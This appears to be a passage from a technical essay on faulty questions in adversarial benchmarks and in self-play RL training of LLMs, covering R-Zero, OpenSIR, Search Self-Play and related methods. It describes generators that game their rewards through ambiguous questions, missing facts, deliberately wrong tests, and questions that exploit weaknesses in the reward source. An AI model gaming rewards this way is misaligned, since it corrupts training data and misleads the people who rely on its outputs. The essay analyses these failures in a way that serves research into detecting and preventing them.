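The filter could produce many of these faults even if the prize money had no effect. In an invented example, contributors submit 1,000 questions in good faith, and 50 of them are faulty. The models fail 10 per cent of the sound questions and 95 per cent of the faulty ones. The organisers keep only the questions that the models fail.

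| Type of question | Submitted | Share that models fail | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 950 | 10% | 95 |
| Faulty | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 142.5 |

The filter removes nine-tenths of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones, so faulty questions rise from 5 per cent of the submissions to a third of the questions it keeps, even though nobody tried to cheat. To bring the share back to 5 per cent, reviewers would have to catch about nine in ten of the faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones.

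An incentive acts before the filter, by changing what people submit. Suppose the prospect of a prize leads contributors to submit 100 faulty questions among the 1,000, perhaps because they check less carefully once the models have failed. The filter then keeps 90 sound questions and 95 faulty ones, so just over half of the questions kept are faulty. The filter alone raises the faulty share from 5 per cent to a third, and the incentive raises it further to about half.

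HLE filtered out enough questions for selection to matter. Contributors tried about 70,000 questions on the models, which failed about 13,000 of them, or 19 per cent. If 3 per cent of the 70,000 were faulty and the models failed 95 per cent of those, about 2,000 of the 13,000 would have been faulty. That is 15 per cent, almost the same as the organisers' later estimate. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores the expert review and the 3 per cent fault rate is a guess. But it shows that selection could produce the fault rates found in the audits without careless or dishonest contributors.

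A contributor could also alter a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested, for instance, changing the number of options. Models might fail a new version because it was harder or because it contained a new mistake, and a contributor who stopped at the first version they failed might not know which. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a trained generator towards questions that models fail, but does so automatically and faster.

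The published audits cannot separate the two effects because they covered only questions that had passed the filter. An audit of the rejected submissions would help. If few of those had faults, the filter was probably responsible for most of the faults among the accepted questions.

Models answered some questions correctly when Phan and colleagues tested them on the finished set, since a model's response varies from one attempt to the next. Phan and colleagues kept these questions. Removing them would have cut mostly sound questions, leaving a higher share of flawed ones.

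### Requiring that someone else gets the answer

Two earlier datasets also wanted questions that somebody would fail, but they made success depend on other people agreeing with the writer.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers tried to produce statements that the current model would label wrongly. If the model did so, other people had to confirm the writer's label. The rule therefore rewards examples that mislead a model but not a human reader. The human check should also reject examples where the model appears wrong only because the writer's label is wrong.

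This works well when ordinary readers can judge the answer. It would have been much harder to apply to HLE, where checking an answer may take a specialist several hours, and the specialist may not know the one paper that settles the question.

*GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues, paid writers of specialised science questions bonuses when experts in the field answered correctly and when skilled people from outside it did not. This rule rewards questions that depend on expertise, and it closely resembles the regret reward in PAIRED, with the expert as the antagonist and the non-expert as the learner. If a question's answer key is wrong, the experts are normally marked wrong along with the non-experts, so the writer loses the bonus for expert success.

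In the invented example, such a check could remove most of the faulty questions. Suppose an expert answers the 95 sound and 47.5 faulty questions that the models failed, without seeing the key, and matches the key on 80 per cent of the sound questions and 10 per cent of the faulty ones. Keeping only the matches leaves 76 sound questions and about 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from a third to 6 per cent. The check also discards a fifth of the sound questions, presumably including many of the hardest.

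HLE's organisers were looking for questions at the frontier of human knowledge, where even good experts often fail, so a strict rule of this kind would have excluded some of the questions they most wanted. They relied on reviewers' judgement instead and accepted a higher risk of error. That looks like the wrong choice for a public benchmark used to compare models, at least in subjects where a second expert was available. Expert agreement has limits too, since an expert can share the writer's misconception or guess which of two readings the writer intended.

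### Training on questions that fool a model

Adversarial collection still has some use despite these problems. People who use it argue that the incentive leads writers to write harder examples, and that these help remove the accidental patterns that models exploit in ordinary datasets. Research on reading comprehension provides good evidence for this argument.

In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo and colleagues paid online workers to read Wikipedia passages and write questions about them that a model could not answer. They used three models in turn, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and named the dataset AdversarialQA. Every answer had to be a stretch of text from the passage, so a wrong answer was much easier to spot than in HLE.

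Bartolo and new co-authors then trained models on the collection in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A RoBERTa model trained on about 88,000 ordinary questions from the SQuAD dataset scored 86.3 on similar questions, but only 26.7 on the hardest test, the questions that workers had written to defeat RoBERTa. Adding 30,000 adversarial questions to its training data doubled its score on the hardest test to 54.2, and it scored 86.9 on the ordinary questions. The adversarial test questions came from the same collection process as the added training questions, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with their style.

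Human-written adversarial questions are expensive, so the researchers also trained a language model to write them. It received a passage and a chosen answer and produced a question to match. Nobody rewarded this generator for the learner's failures. It only imitated examples, but imitation was enough to bring some faults along. The researchers checked 30 questions from each version by hand:

- Trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, the generator produced 27 valid questions out of 30.
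- Trained on AdversarialQA alone, it produced 23.
- Trained on both, it produced 28.

Most of the faulty questions were well-formed but did not match the answer they came with. This happened often when the generator attempted something complex. Each sample had only 30 questions, so the difference between 23 and 27 valid questions could be chance. But the versions trained on the separate parts of AdversarialQA did no better, with 21 to 23 valid questions each.

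The researchers tried several ways to clean up the output. One discarded a question if the model that had selected the answer was not confident in its choice. Another trained several question-answering models from different random starting points and kept or discarded each question based on how well they agreed on the answer. A third method, relabelling, kept the question but replaced its answer with one from a trained model. In this setting, filtering by agreement worked better than methods that tried to maximise diversity or estimate each example's influence on training.

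An agreement filter keeps a question when several models converge on an answer, whereas Humanity's Last Exam keeps questions that all the models get wrong. Several models are unlikely to agree with an answer that doesn't match the question, so the agreement filter can remove many faulty questions. It can also remove valid questions that are too hard for the models, and it will miss any mistake they share.

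Machine-written questions could not replace the human ones. On the questions written to defeat BERT, a learner trained only on unfiltered machine-written questions scored 44.1, compared with 65.3 for the learner trained on human-written data that included AdversarialQA. Machine-written questions did help when added to human-written data. The full method raised the best known score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 points and improved results on nine of twelve other datasets. Workers then wrote new questions to fool the trained models. Counting only validated errors, they fooled the improved model 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for the best model trained without machine-written data.

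## A generator with no answer key: R-Zero

Each question in Humanity's Last Exam came with an answer from its writer, who was usually a specialist. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such people. Their method starts from a single language model and uses no outside problems or answers. One copy of the model, the generator, writes maths problems, and a second copy, the learner, attempts them. The learner's most common answer to each problem serves as the reference answer, which is called a pseudo-label because it comes from the learner itself and may be wrong.

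R-Zero rewards its generator most when half of the learner's answers match the most common one, and less when nearly all or very few of them do. It does not use the stumping reward.

### The training loop

Huang and colleagues chose maths because its answers are objective enough to vote on without a code executor or other outside check. One iteration runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a batch of problems. Its prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. Any output without the required question tags gets a reward of 0.
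2. The learner answers each problem ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it.
3. GRPO updates the generator with a reward based on p. After five updates, the generator's training stops for this iteration.
4. The generator writes 8,000 new problems and the learner answers each of them ten times. A filter keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the answers match the pseudo-label.
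5. The learner trains on these problems for 15 steps. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other answer.

The prompt also asks the generator for the answer to its own problem, but the learner's vote decides the pseudo-label.

The main part of the generator's reward is

r_uncertainty = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do. A penalty then discourages the generator from writing the same problem over and over. The trainer groups the problems in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and subtracts each group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a problem with 31 near-copies loses 32/128, or 0.25. The final reward is

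r = max(0, r_uncertainty − r_repetition)

To justify aiming at one half, Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound from earlier research:

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

Here D is the KL divergence between the learner's current policy and the best one, which they use to measure how much the learner could still gain, and β is a training constant. The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5.

Apart from the constant, Rutherford and colleagues used this formula to select mazes. But their solve rate counted correct solutions, whereas p measures only agreement among the learner's attempts, which can agree on a wrong answer. If the learner makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, p is 1. The generator then gets no reward for a problem that exposed a consistent error, and the filter discards the problem.

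### What an even split can mean

The question "In how many ways can six people form three pairs?" can be read in two ways. The answer is 15 if only the pairings matter, and 90 if there is a first, a second and a third pair. Suppose half of the learner's attempts take each reading. The table compares this question with some others, before any repetition penalty.

| Problem | The learner's ten answers | p | Reward | Passes the filter |
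|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, well-posed | 10 correct | 1 | 0 | No |
| Moderate, well-posed | 8 correct, 2 wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| Hard, well-posed | 5 correct, 5 different errors | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Two defensible readings | 5 for each reading | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Needed fact missing | 10 different guesses | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Needed fact missing | 5 identical guesses, 5 different ones | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

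R-Zero's reward improves on the stumping reward in one respect, because a question that scatters the learner's answers now earns only 0.2. But the ambiguous question earns the maximum of 1, two and a half times as much as the well-posed problem with 80 per cent agreement. A question with a missing fact can also earn the maximum if the learner often makes the same assumption about it.

A well-posed problem can also get a reward of 1, so the formula doesn't favour ambiguity as such. But it can't distinguish well-posed problems from ambiguous ones, and ambiguity may be the easier way to get that reward. A well-posed problem gets 1 only if its difficulty matches the current learner's ability quite closely, while ambiguous wording can divide the answers even when the mathematics is easy.

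One of the ambiguous question's two readings becomes the pseudo-label, more or less by chance, and training the learner on it makes the other reading less probable. This limits the damage a little. Once the learner consistently uses one reading, p rises and the generator gets less reward for that kind of wording, so it would need to find another ambiguity.

Huang and colleagues say the filter implicitly controls quality, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, or its pseudo-label is unreliable. That seems right when the answers are scattered. However, a question with two equally popular readings falls in the middle of the range the filter keeps. The filter also discards problems on which at least eight in ten answers agree, where the vote is probably most reliable, and keeps some where only three in ten support the label.

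### Benchmark gains, and a decline after three iterations

R-Zero still improved its learners. The project page for *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. In the second column, the learner trained on problems from an untrained generator.

| Model | Before training | Untrained generator | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
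|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

The smaller model gained 6.49 points in total, 5.48 of them in the first iteration. Training the generator helped, since an untrained one produced a gain of only 1.78 points. The model also improved outside maths, rising from 20.88 to 27.55 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines.

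Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the repetition penalty, the smaller model's maths average fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Without the filter, it fell to 47.35, and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69. They attribute the losses without the filter to noisy data that probably included ambiguous or ill-posed questions. But the filter controls difficulty as well as quality, so we can't tell from these scores how many faulty questions it removed.

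R-Zero also worked as preparation for ordinary training. The 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero before training on labelled maths problems than when it trained on the labelled problems alone.

The models did not keep improving. After a fourth iteration, the 4B model's maths average dropped to 46.52, lower than after the first. A 1.7B model levelled off after one iteration and declined after two, while a 0.6B model declined after one. The larger models declined later, but all three still scored well above their starting points.

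R-Zero's gains also depend on the starting model. The results above all come from base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) ran R-Zero on four models that had already been trained to follow instructions or given further training in reasoning. The maths average rose by 1.59 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.43 on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but fell by 2.67 on Qwen3-8B. Some of the large gain on base models may therefore come from skills that later training usually supplies. Kwan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on these four models to the narrow range of R-Zero's problems.

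### Harder questions or worse questions

Huang and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels on 200 problems sampled after each of the first three iterations, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. On this measure, 79 per cent of the pseudo-labels were right after the first iteration, 69 per cent after the second and 63 per cent after the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge gave lower figures for the 4B model, with 71.0, 56.2 and 48.8 per cent right after the same three iterations and 42.2 per cent after the fourth.

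The two judges differ by 14 points at the third iteration, more than sampling error would explain. Either judge may get a hard problem wrong, and its answer to an ambiguous problem shows only which interpretation it used. But both series fall steeply, so the decline is probably real.

This may have happened because the problems became harder and the majority made more mistakes, or because more of the problems were faulty. The filter kept the same range of agreement in every iteration, so a more divided vote is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The majority also became less reliable at similar levels of agreement, as it would if several attempts made the same error on a hard problem or the same assumption about a faulty one.

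Huang and colleagues favour the explanation that the problems became harder. They gave the learner from the first iteration all three sets of problems and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. It scored 59 per cent on the first set, 53 on the second and 47 on the third. The learner was fixed, so the problems must have changed. But its score would also have fallen if more of the problems were ambiguous, because the learner and GPT-4o would more often have chosen different readings. The untrained base model did not show the same steady decline. It scored 48 per cent on the first set, 52.5 on the second and 44 on the third.

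A fall in label accuracy from 79 to 63 per cent could come entirely from harder problems or entirely from faulty ones. If every problem is well-posed, the majority answer is wrong more often because the problems are harder. But the majority could also stay right on 79 per cent of well-posed problems while the share of faulty problems, on which no pseudo-label matches the judge's answer, rises from none to 20 per cent. Label accuracy would then fall to 0.79 × 0.8, or about 63 per cent.

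The right repair depends on which of the two causes is at work. If the problems are harder, a stronger model could supply better labels, but if they are faulty, it may only choose one reading more consistently, and it would be better to reject them. To tell the causes apart, people or software must check the problems themselves. Lai and colleagues used software for this in later work on integrals. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but not the validity of the questions.

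Huang and colleagues also doubt that wrong labels are the main reason benchmark scores decline. The 0.6B model began to decline when about 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49 per cent, so no single threshold applies to every model. Wrong labels could still be a cause, since fewer of them may be enough to harm a small model. They suggest that model collapse, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases, may be more fundamental.

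One experiment in R-Zero supports the idea that the bias is internal. A single model played both roles, instead of two separate copies. Gemini judged 63.4 per cent of the labels correct after the first iteration and only 32.6 per cent after the third, and the maths average declined from the first iteration onwards. R-Zero suggests that a model may be overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

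### More variety and some human examples

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty does not detect. The penalty compares problems only within a batch, so the generator can return to an old problem in a later iteration without being penalized. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits counts as new when it is reworded to be about cars and wheels. In the paper's measurements, R-Zero's penalty fell during training while repetition rose, both across and within iterations.

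Their method, R-Diverse, has a separate model translate each problem into a short Python program with the names of objects removed. R-Diverse then compares the programs, which should look alike if two problems need the same reasoning. The generator loses reward when its problems resemble either the closest past problem or past problems in general. About 30 per cent of the learner's training data comes from earlier iterations. With these changes, the 4B model reached a maths average of 50.68 after three iterations and 52.59 after five, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. The 8B model reached 56.46 after five, compared with 54.69.

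These are good results, but R-Diverse keeps a reward that peaks at 50 per cent agreement. It stores only questions that it classes as valid, for example those with agreement between 30 and 80 per cent. The question about the three pairs would pass that test. A generator that wrote many variants of it would lose reward for repetition, but a new ambiguous question would earn as much as a new well-posed one. The main results are benchmark scores, which don't show how many of the questions were sound.

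*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors had worked on R-Zero, adds a small amount of outside data. Its method, R-Few, takes 1 or 5 per cent (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the generator writes a question, R-Few gives it between zero and five of these examples. The learner trains on a mixture of the examples and generated questions, all of middling difficulty, with extra weight on the human examples.

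Across nine maths and general benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few at 1 per cent and 56.7 with R-Few at 5 per cent. General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct, averaged 56.0. For the 4B models, R-Few at 5 per cent averaged 50.7, below General-Reasoner's 54.3.

Yu and colleagues intend the examples to keep the generator's questions correct and meaningful. That is plausible, since a model given a few sound questions is more likely to write another. But the learner also trains directly on reliable answers, so higher benchmark scores alone don't show that the generated questions improved. The generator's reward still peaks at 50 per cent agreement, though the published pseudocode penalises invalid questions without defining "invalid".

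### Checking the questions themselves

Kwan and colleagues did measure validity directly. In OpenSIR, one model both writes and solves the problems, starting from the single example "What is 1+1?" Like R-Zero, OpenSIR takes its reference answers from a majority vote, but it aims for higher agreement. The part of the reward that depends on agreement is zero below 50 per cent and above 90 per cent, and peaks at 70 per cent. Other parts of the reward favour longer solutions, unfamiliar topics and correct formatting.

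Moving the peak changes which ambiguous questions earn the most, but the generator can still gain by writing them. With ten attempts, a question that splits the answers five to five now earns only 0.1 for agreement. An ambiguous question that splits them seven to three earns 1, more than the 0.55 for a well-posed problem with eight matching answers.

Annotators read 50 problems from each of three stages of OpenSIR's training, mixed with problems from two standard datasets. They counted a problem as invalid if it had a logical flaw, missing information or an ambiguity. Fewer than half of the generated problems were valid at the start, but 47 of 50 were valid by the end, and the annotators ranked the later problems as harder. A generator that trains against a majority vote can therefore learn to write better questions, at least with OpenSIR's other rewards in place. The annotators also read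 50 problems from R-Zero, but only to classify their topics, so there is no such comparison for R-Zero.

In a second test, Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum agreement. They trained three versions of OpenSIR, sampled 300 problems from each and had GPT-5 answer every problem eight times.

| Minimum agreement | Pseudo-labels that match GPT-5's majority | GPT-5's solve rate | Learner's maths average |
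|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.8% | 89.8% | 29.57 |
| 30% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 27.81 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 78.3% | 25.97 |

Allowing lower agreement made the problems somewhat harder for GPT-5 and the pseudo-labels much less reliable, and the learner ended up worse. Kwan and colleagues call their measure of pseudo-label reliability "validity" and conclude that problems with low agreement are more often invalid than difficult. But the measure is closer to label accuracy, because a well-posed problem with a wrong pseudo-label also fails it.

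Together, the two tests roughly separate faulty questions from wrong labels. In the version with a 50 per cent minimum, about 29 per cent of pseudo-labels differed from GPT-5's answers, but the annotators found only 6 per cent of the final problems invalid. If the samples are comparable, at least 23 of those 29 percentage points come from well-posed problems on which either the learner's majority or GPT-5 was wrong. The annotators checked only 50 problems, so the true share of invalid problems could be as high as 17 per cent, but at least 12 points would still come from well-posed problems.

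GPT-5's answers suggest something similar at the 10 per cent minimum. Its solve rate of 78 per cent appears to measure agreement with its own majority answer, since the labels match that answer on only 42 per cent of problems. So GPT-5 usually gave the same answer each time, but it often differed from the learner's. Many of these problems may have been sound but too hard for the learner. This is weaker evidence than the annotators' reading, because a strong model can also interpret an ambiguous question the same way eight times.

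These results are for OpenSIR, so they can't establish why R-Zero's labels got worse. But they show that label accuracy is a poor measure of how many questions are faulty, and that the learner can end up with many wrong labels even when nearly all of the generator's questions are valid.

### How far training can go without outside labels

If the labels are a separate problem from the questions, a better generator won't be enough. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examine RLVR without externally provided correct answers in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They distinguish intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own signals, from external ones. R-Zero's majority vote, also used in Self-Questioning Language Models, is an intrinsic reward.

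He and colleagues find that intrinsic rewards bring early gains but have limits as training scales up. They describe a ceiling set by how the model's confidence relates to correctness. A majority vote, for example, rewards the answer the model already favors, which helps when that answer is right but reinforces the mistake when it is wrong.

Intrinsic rewards remain useful for training on small datasets at test time, when a model adapts to the problems it has to solve. He and colleagues also propose the Model Collapse Step as a practical indicator of how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning. They explore external rewards for tasks where checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, but the evidence that these rewards can get past the ceiling is still preliminary.

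## Rewarding the form of a question: format rewards, answerability scores and filters

In R-Zero, the generator receives zero reward for output that lacks the required question tags. Rules like this are common because a program can apply them instantly, without evaluating any mathematics.

A format reward is a reward for output in the required form, whatever its content. Developers often give one to the learner, because a verifier can mark only an answer it can extract. The learner gets the reward for putting its final answer inside tags or a box, even if the answer is wrong. For a generator, the format check may look for a question between two tags, a reference answer that parses as a number, or a list of tests with the inputs and outputs in the right places. Developers add a bonus for correct form, subtract a penalty for malformed output, or set the whole reward to zero when the form is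 wrong.

If an output passes the format check, the learner can receive the question and the verifier can compare attempts with the reference answer. But the question may still have no answer, or several.

### A well-formed question with a fact missing

Suppose a generator writes this inside the correct tags: "A rectangular tank is 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. A pump fills it at 50 litres a minute. How many minutes does the pump take to fill the tank?" The reference answer is 60, which is right for a tank 1 metre deep, but the question doesn't give the depth. In all eight attempts, the learner either assumes a different depth or replies that the depth is missing.

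| Output | Format check | s | Reward, 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank question without the depth | Passes | 0 | 1 |
| Same question with "1 metre deep" added | Passes | 1 | 0 |
| Complete question, but with a tag missing | Fails | No attempts | 0 |

The format check rejects a sound question if a tag is missing, but accepts a correctly formatted question that nobody can answer. Leaving the depth out of the question raises the generator's reward from 0 to 1 without affecting the format.

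A format bonus also stops having any effect once the generator has learned the format. Suppose the generator gets a stumping reward of 1 − s, plus 0.2 for correct tags. When every output in a GRPO group has the tags, the bonus raises each reward and the group mean by 0.2, so the advantages are the same as without it.

### Earlier attempts to reward fluency and answerability

Years before RLVR, researchers tried to reward more than a question's form. The question generators of the late 2010s were much smaller networks that wrote questions about a given passage. Developers usually trained them to imitate human questions, and some then applied reinforcement learning with scores intended to measure quality. A fluency score measured how probable the wording was under a language model. An answerability score measured how closely a question-answering model's answer, given the passage, matched the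 intended one.

Hosking and Riedel (2019) tested such rewards in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*. Reinforcement learning raised the scores it optimised, but a human evaluation showed that these scores agreed poorly with people's judgement of the questions. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the generator had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward source.

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*. They rewarded fluency, relevance and answerability, and the automatic scores generally improved. But the questions themselves improved only under rewards that correlated well with human judgement, such as relevance. Optimising for answerability led to poor questions.

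One possible reason is that a model can find the intended answer to a vague question if only one name in the passage fits. Using a current model, which reads far better than those of 2019, does not remove this weakness, because no reader can find a second answer that the passage leaves out.

### Search Self-Play

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines an answerability test with the plain stumping reward. The learner is a search agent, a language model that answers questions by querying a search engine, which here covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the generator. It receives an answer, searches for related facts, and writes a question that should lead to that answer. Given "Castle Drogo", for example, it asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon whose architect created the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll.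 The learner makes five attempts without seeing the generator's searches, and the generator earns 1 − s.

Nobody writes questions for this system, but the 50,000 starting answers do come from public datasets.

Lu and colleagues recognised that the generator could win this game by writing incorrect questions that the learner can never solve. They first apply some simple rules, which reject an output if:

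- it has no question inside the required tags, or the question is empty;
- the question is too short;
- the generator made no search;
- the question contains the answer.

The tank question would pass the rules about tags, length and the answer, and the generator could satisfy the remaining rule by searching for anything. The rules mainly save computation by rejecting some questions before a check that needs more of it. In that check, the system gives every document that the generator's searches returned to a model that cannot search. If this model fails to produce the reference answer, the system discards the question.

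Lu and colleagues describe a method in which the learner takes the open-book test. But in their experiments, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, takes it by default, which makes sampling more efficient.

The test makes the stumping reward similar to PAIRED's. For a question that passes, the open-book model's score is 1, so 1 − s is that score minus the learner's average score. The open-book model serves as the antagonist, and its advantage over the learner is access to the documents. A question with a missing fact or a wrong reference answer should normally fail the test, because the documents give the open-book model no reason to choose the reference answer.

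### What the open-book test contributes

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the test. They also tried mixing in unrelated documents from the searches for other questions in the batch. The table gives average accuracy on three general question sets and four multi-hop sets, whose questions require several linked facts. The first row gives the untrained model's average scores on the same sets.

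| Training | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the test, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the test, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With the test, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the test, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the open-book test, self-play barely improved the model. The simple rules presumably still applied in that run, so on their own they seem to have done little to protect the training. Adding the test raised the general score by nine points, which is too large a gain to be explained by the choice of test questions. The evidence for using exactly four unrelated documents is weaker, because the multi-hop scores fall, rise and fall again as the number of documents increases.

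Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of invalid questions. This is likely, but they did not have people check the questions, and the test also removes valid questions that are too hard for the open-book model. They accept this loss in return for cleaner training data.

The share of questions passing the checks rose during training from almost none to about half, so each batch had gaps to fill, and the method of filling them affected scores considerably. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the starting model, the average score over all seven sets was 41.4 with dummy problems and 42.4 when the generator kept writing until it had enough valid questions. Reusing earlier valid questions gave 44.4, and emptying the store of old questions every ten steps raised this to 48.7.

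With the test in place, the instruction-trained model's average score rose from 41.5 to 49.5 when both the generator and the learner trained, but only to 44.2 when the generator stayed fixed. The learner soon solved about nine in ten of the fixed generator's questions, and its scores on two of the question sets rose and then fell.

### Questions that still pass

The generator earns a positive reward only for questions that pass, so training also pushes it towards questions that the open-book model can answer with the documents. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the generator received the answer "Otis Williams", searched for that name, and wrote the two-word question "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but the documents featured Williams, so an open-book model could give the expected answer. The learner, which had to do its own searching, answered David Ruffin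 in one attempt, which was marked wrong, and Otis Williams in another.

If two of five attempts name Williams, this question gets a reward of 0.6. A precise question, such as one asking for the group's last surviving original member, would get no reward if the learner always answered it correctly. The generator therefore gets more reward for asking vague questions, as long as its own documents are one-sided.

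A question can also depend on which documents the generator retrieved. Lu and colleagues describe a generator that retrieves five biographies and asks who was born earliest. The question has a clear answer among those five people, but not for a learner searching the whole encyclopedia. They added the unrelated documents to discourage such questions. One of those documents may well describe someone born earlier, and the open-book model would then give a different answer. But a few random documents are unlikely to mention another singer from The Temptations. To expose that ambiguity, the system would need to search for documents using the question, as the learner does.

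The test can also miss errors in the source. If a page is wrong or out of date, the generator and the open-book model can both rely on it and agree on a wrong answer. And the test checks the answer more closely than the question's wording. In one published example, the question asks for a politician who "established" a trading store in Alberta, but according to the learner's summary of the page it found, he bought one. The learner still identified the right man, but a looser description might fit several people.

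### Self-Questioning Language Models

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use no comparable filter in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. One model writes and attempts the questions, starting from a single prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. They acknowledge that nothing in the system ensures that the questions are reasonable or relevant.

The generator's reward depends on the subject. In arithmetic and algebra, the learner makes four attempts and, as in R-Zero, its majority answer serves as the reference answer. The generator earns

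r = 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise

so it earns 1 when the most common answer appears two or three times. It gets nothing when all four attempts agree or all four differ. (The published formula puts the lower limit at zero matches, which cannot occur, but the description of the experiments makes the rule clear.) Like R-Zero's reward, this one can pay in full for a question that is ambiguous or lacks a fact.

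The learner's attempts can even disagree because of how it writes its answer. After 20 training steps, the generator wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The exact value is 3064/13, or about 235.69, but the learner dropped the decimals partway through and answered 235. The expression is well-posed, but the prompt doesn't say how to round, so attempts with the same working could end in different answers.

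In programming, the generator writes a problem with five tests, and the learner's reward is the fraction of tests that its program passes. The generator earns

r = 1 if 0 < fraction passed < 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the problem is to square every number in a list and the learner's program is correct. If the generator writes five correct tests, the program passes them all and the generator earns 0. If one test has the wrong expected output, the program passes four and the generator earns 1. The reward was meant to favour moderate difficulty, but the generator can earn it most easily by making a mistake in one test. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the tests were wrong.

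### How much of the gain is formatting

Chen and colleagues compared full self-play with a baseline that replaced the learner's reward for matching the majority with a format reward. The learner earned 1 for putting its answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. This reward applied to the form of answers, not questions, and they do not specify what the generator earned in these runs. The comparison can therefore show how much the learner gains from formatting practice, but not whether a format reward improves a generator.

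The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, except on Codeforces programming problems, where the model is its coding version. The third row comes from a separate experiment in which the generator was not trained.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Learner rewarded for format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | No test |
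| Self-play, generator never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Full self-play | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

On multiplication, the format reward alone produced 3.5 of the 15.7 points gained, or about a fifth. On linear equations, it produced 11.3 of the 16 points, or about 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model improved at reasoning and did not merely learn to format its answers. The multiplication result supports this fairly well, although the baseline varied a lot between its three runs. The result on equations is much less convincing, because the test has only 100 questions and the remaining gain amounts to fewer than five of them. Each trained score is also the best that its run reached on the test set during 100 steps, which tends to inflate the results.

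Training the generator mattered less on multiplication and equations than on programming. An untrained generator gave nine-tenths of the full gain on multiplication and three-quarters on equations, but only a third on programming, where the learner's reward depends on tests the generator writes.

Other research on RLVR gives more reason to ask for a format baseline. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Rewarding any response with something in the answer box raised the model's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from the format and random rewards. Shao and colleagues argue that training can bring out habits Qwen models already have from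 earlier training, such as reasoning in code, even if the reward teaches them nothing.

Chen and colleagues also ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5 models, so part of their gain may have the same origin. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by about 15 points on Codeforces after self-play, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Search Self-Play has no format-only baseline, but its results suggest a similar effect. The average score across seven question sets rose by 26.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 8.0 for its instruction-trained version and 1.8 for Search-R1, a model already trained as a search agent. The models with the least practice in following instructions and using the search tool gained the most. Lu and colleagues also trained a model only as the generator, without training it to answer questions. Its accuracy still rose from 44.2 to 52.4 on Natural Questions, a general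 question set, but it got worse on multi-hop questions. They attribute the gain to general skill with the search tool, which both generating and answering questions require.

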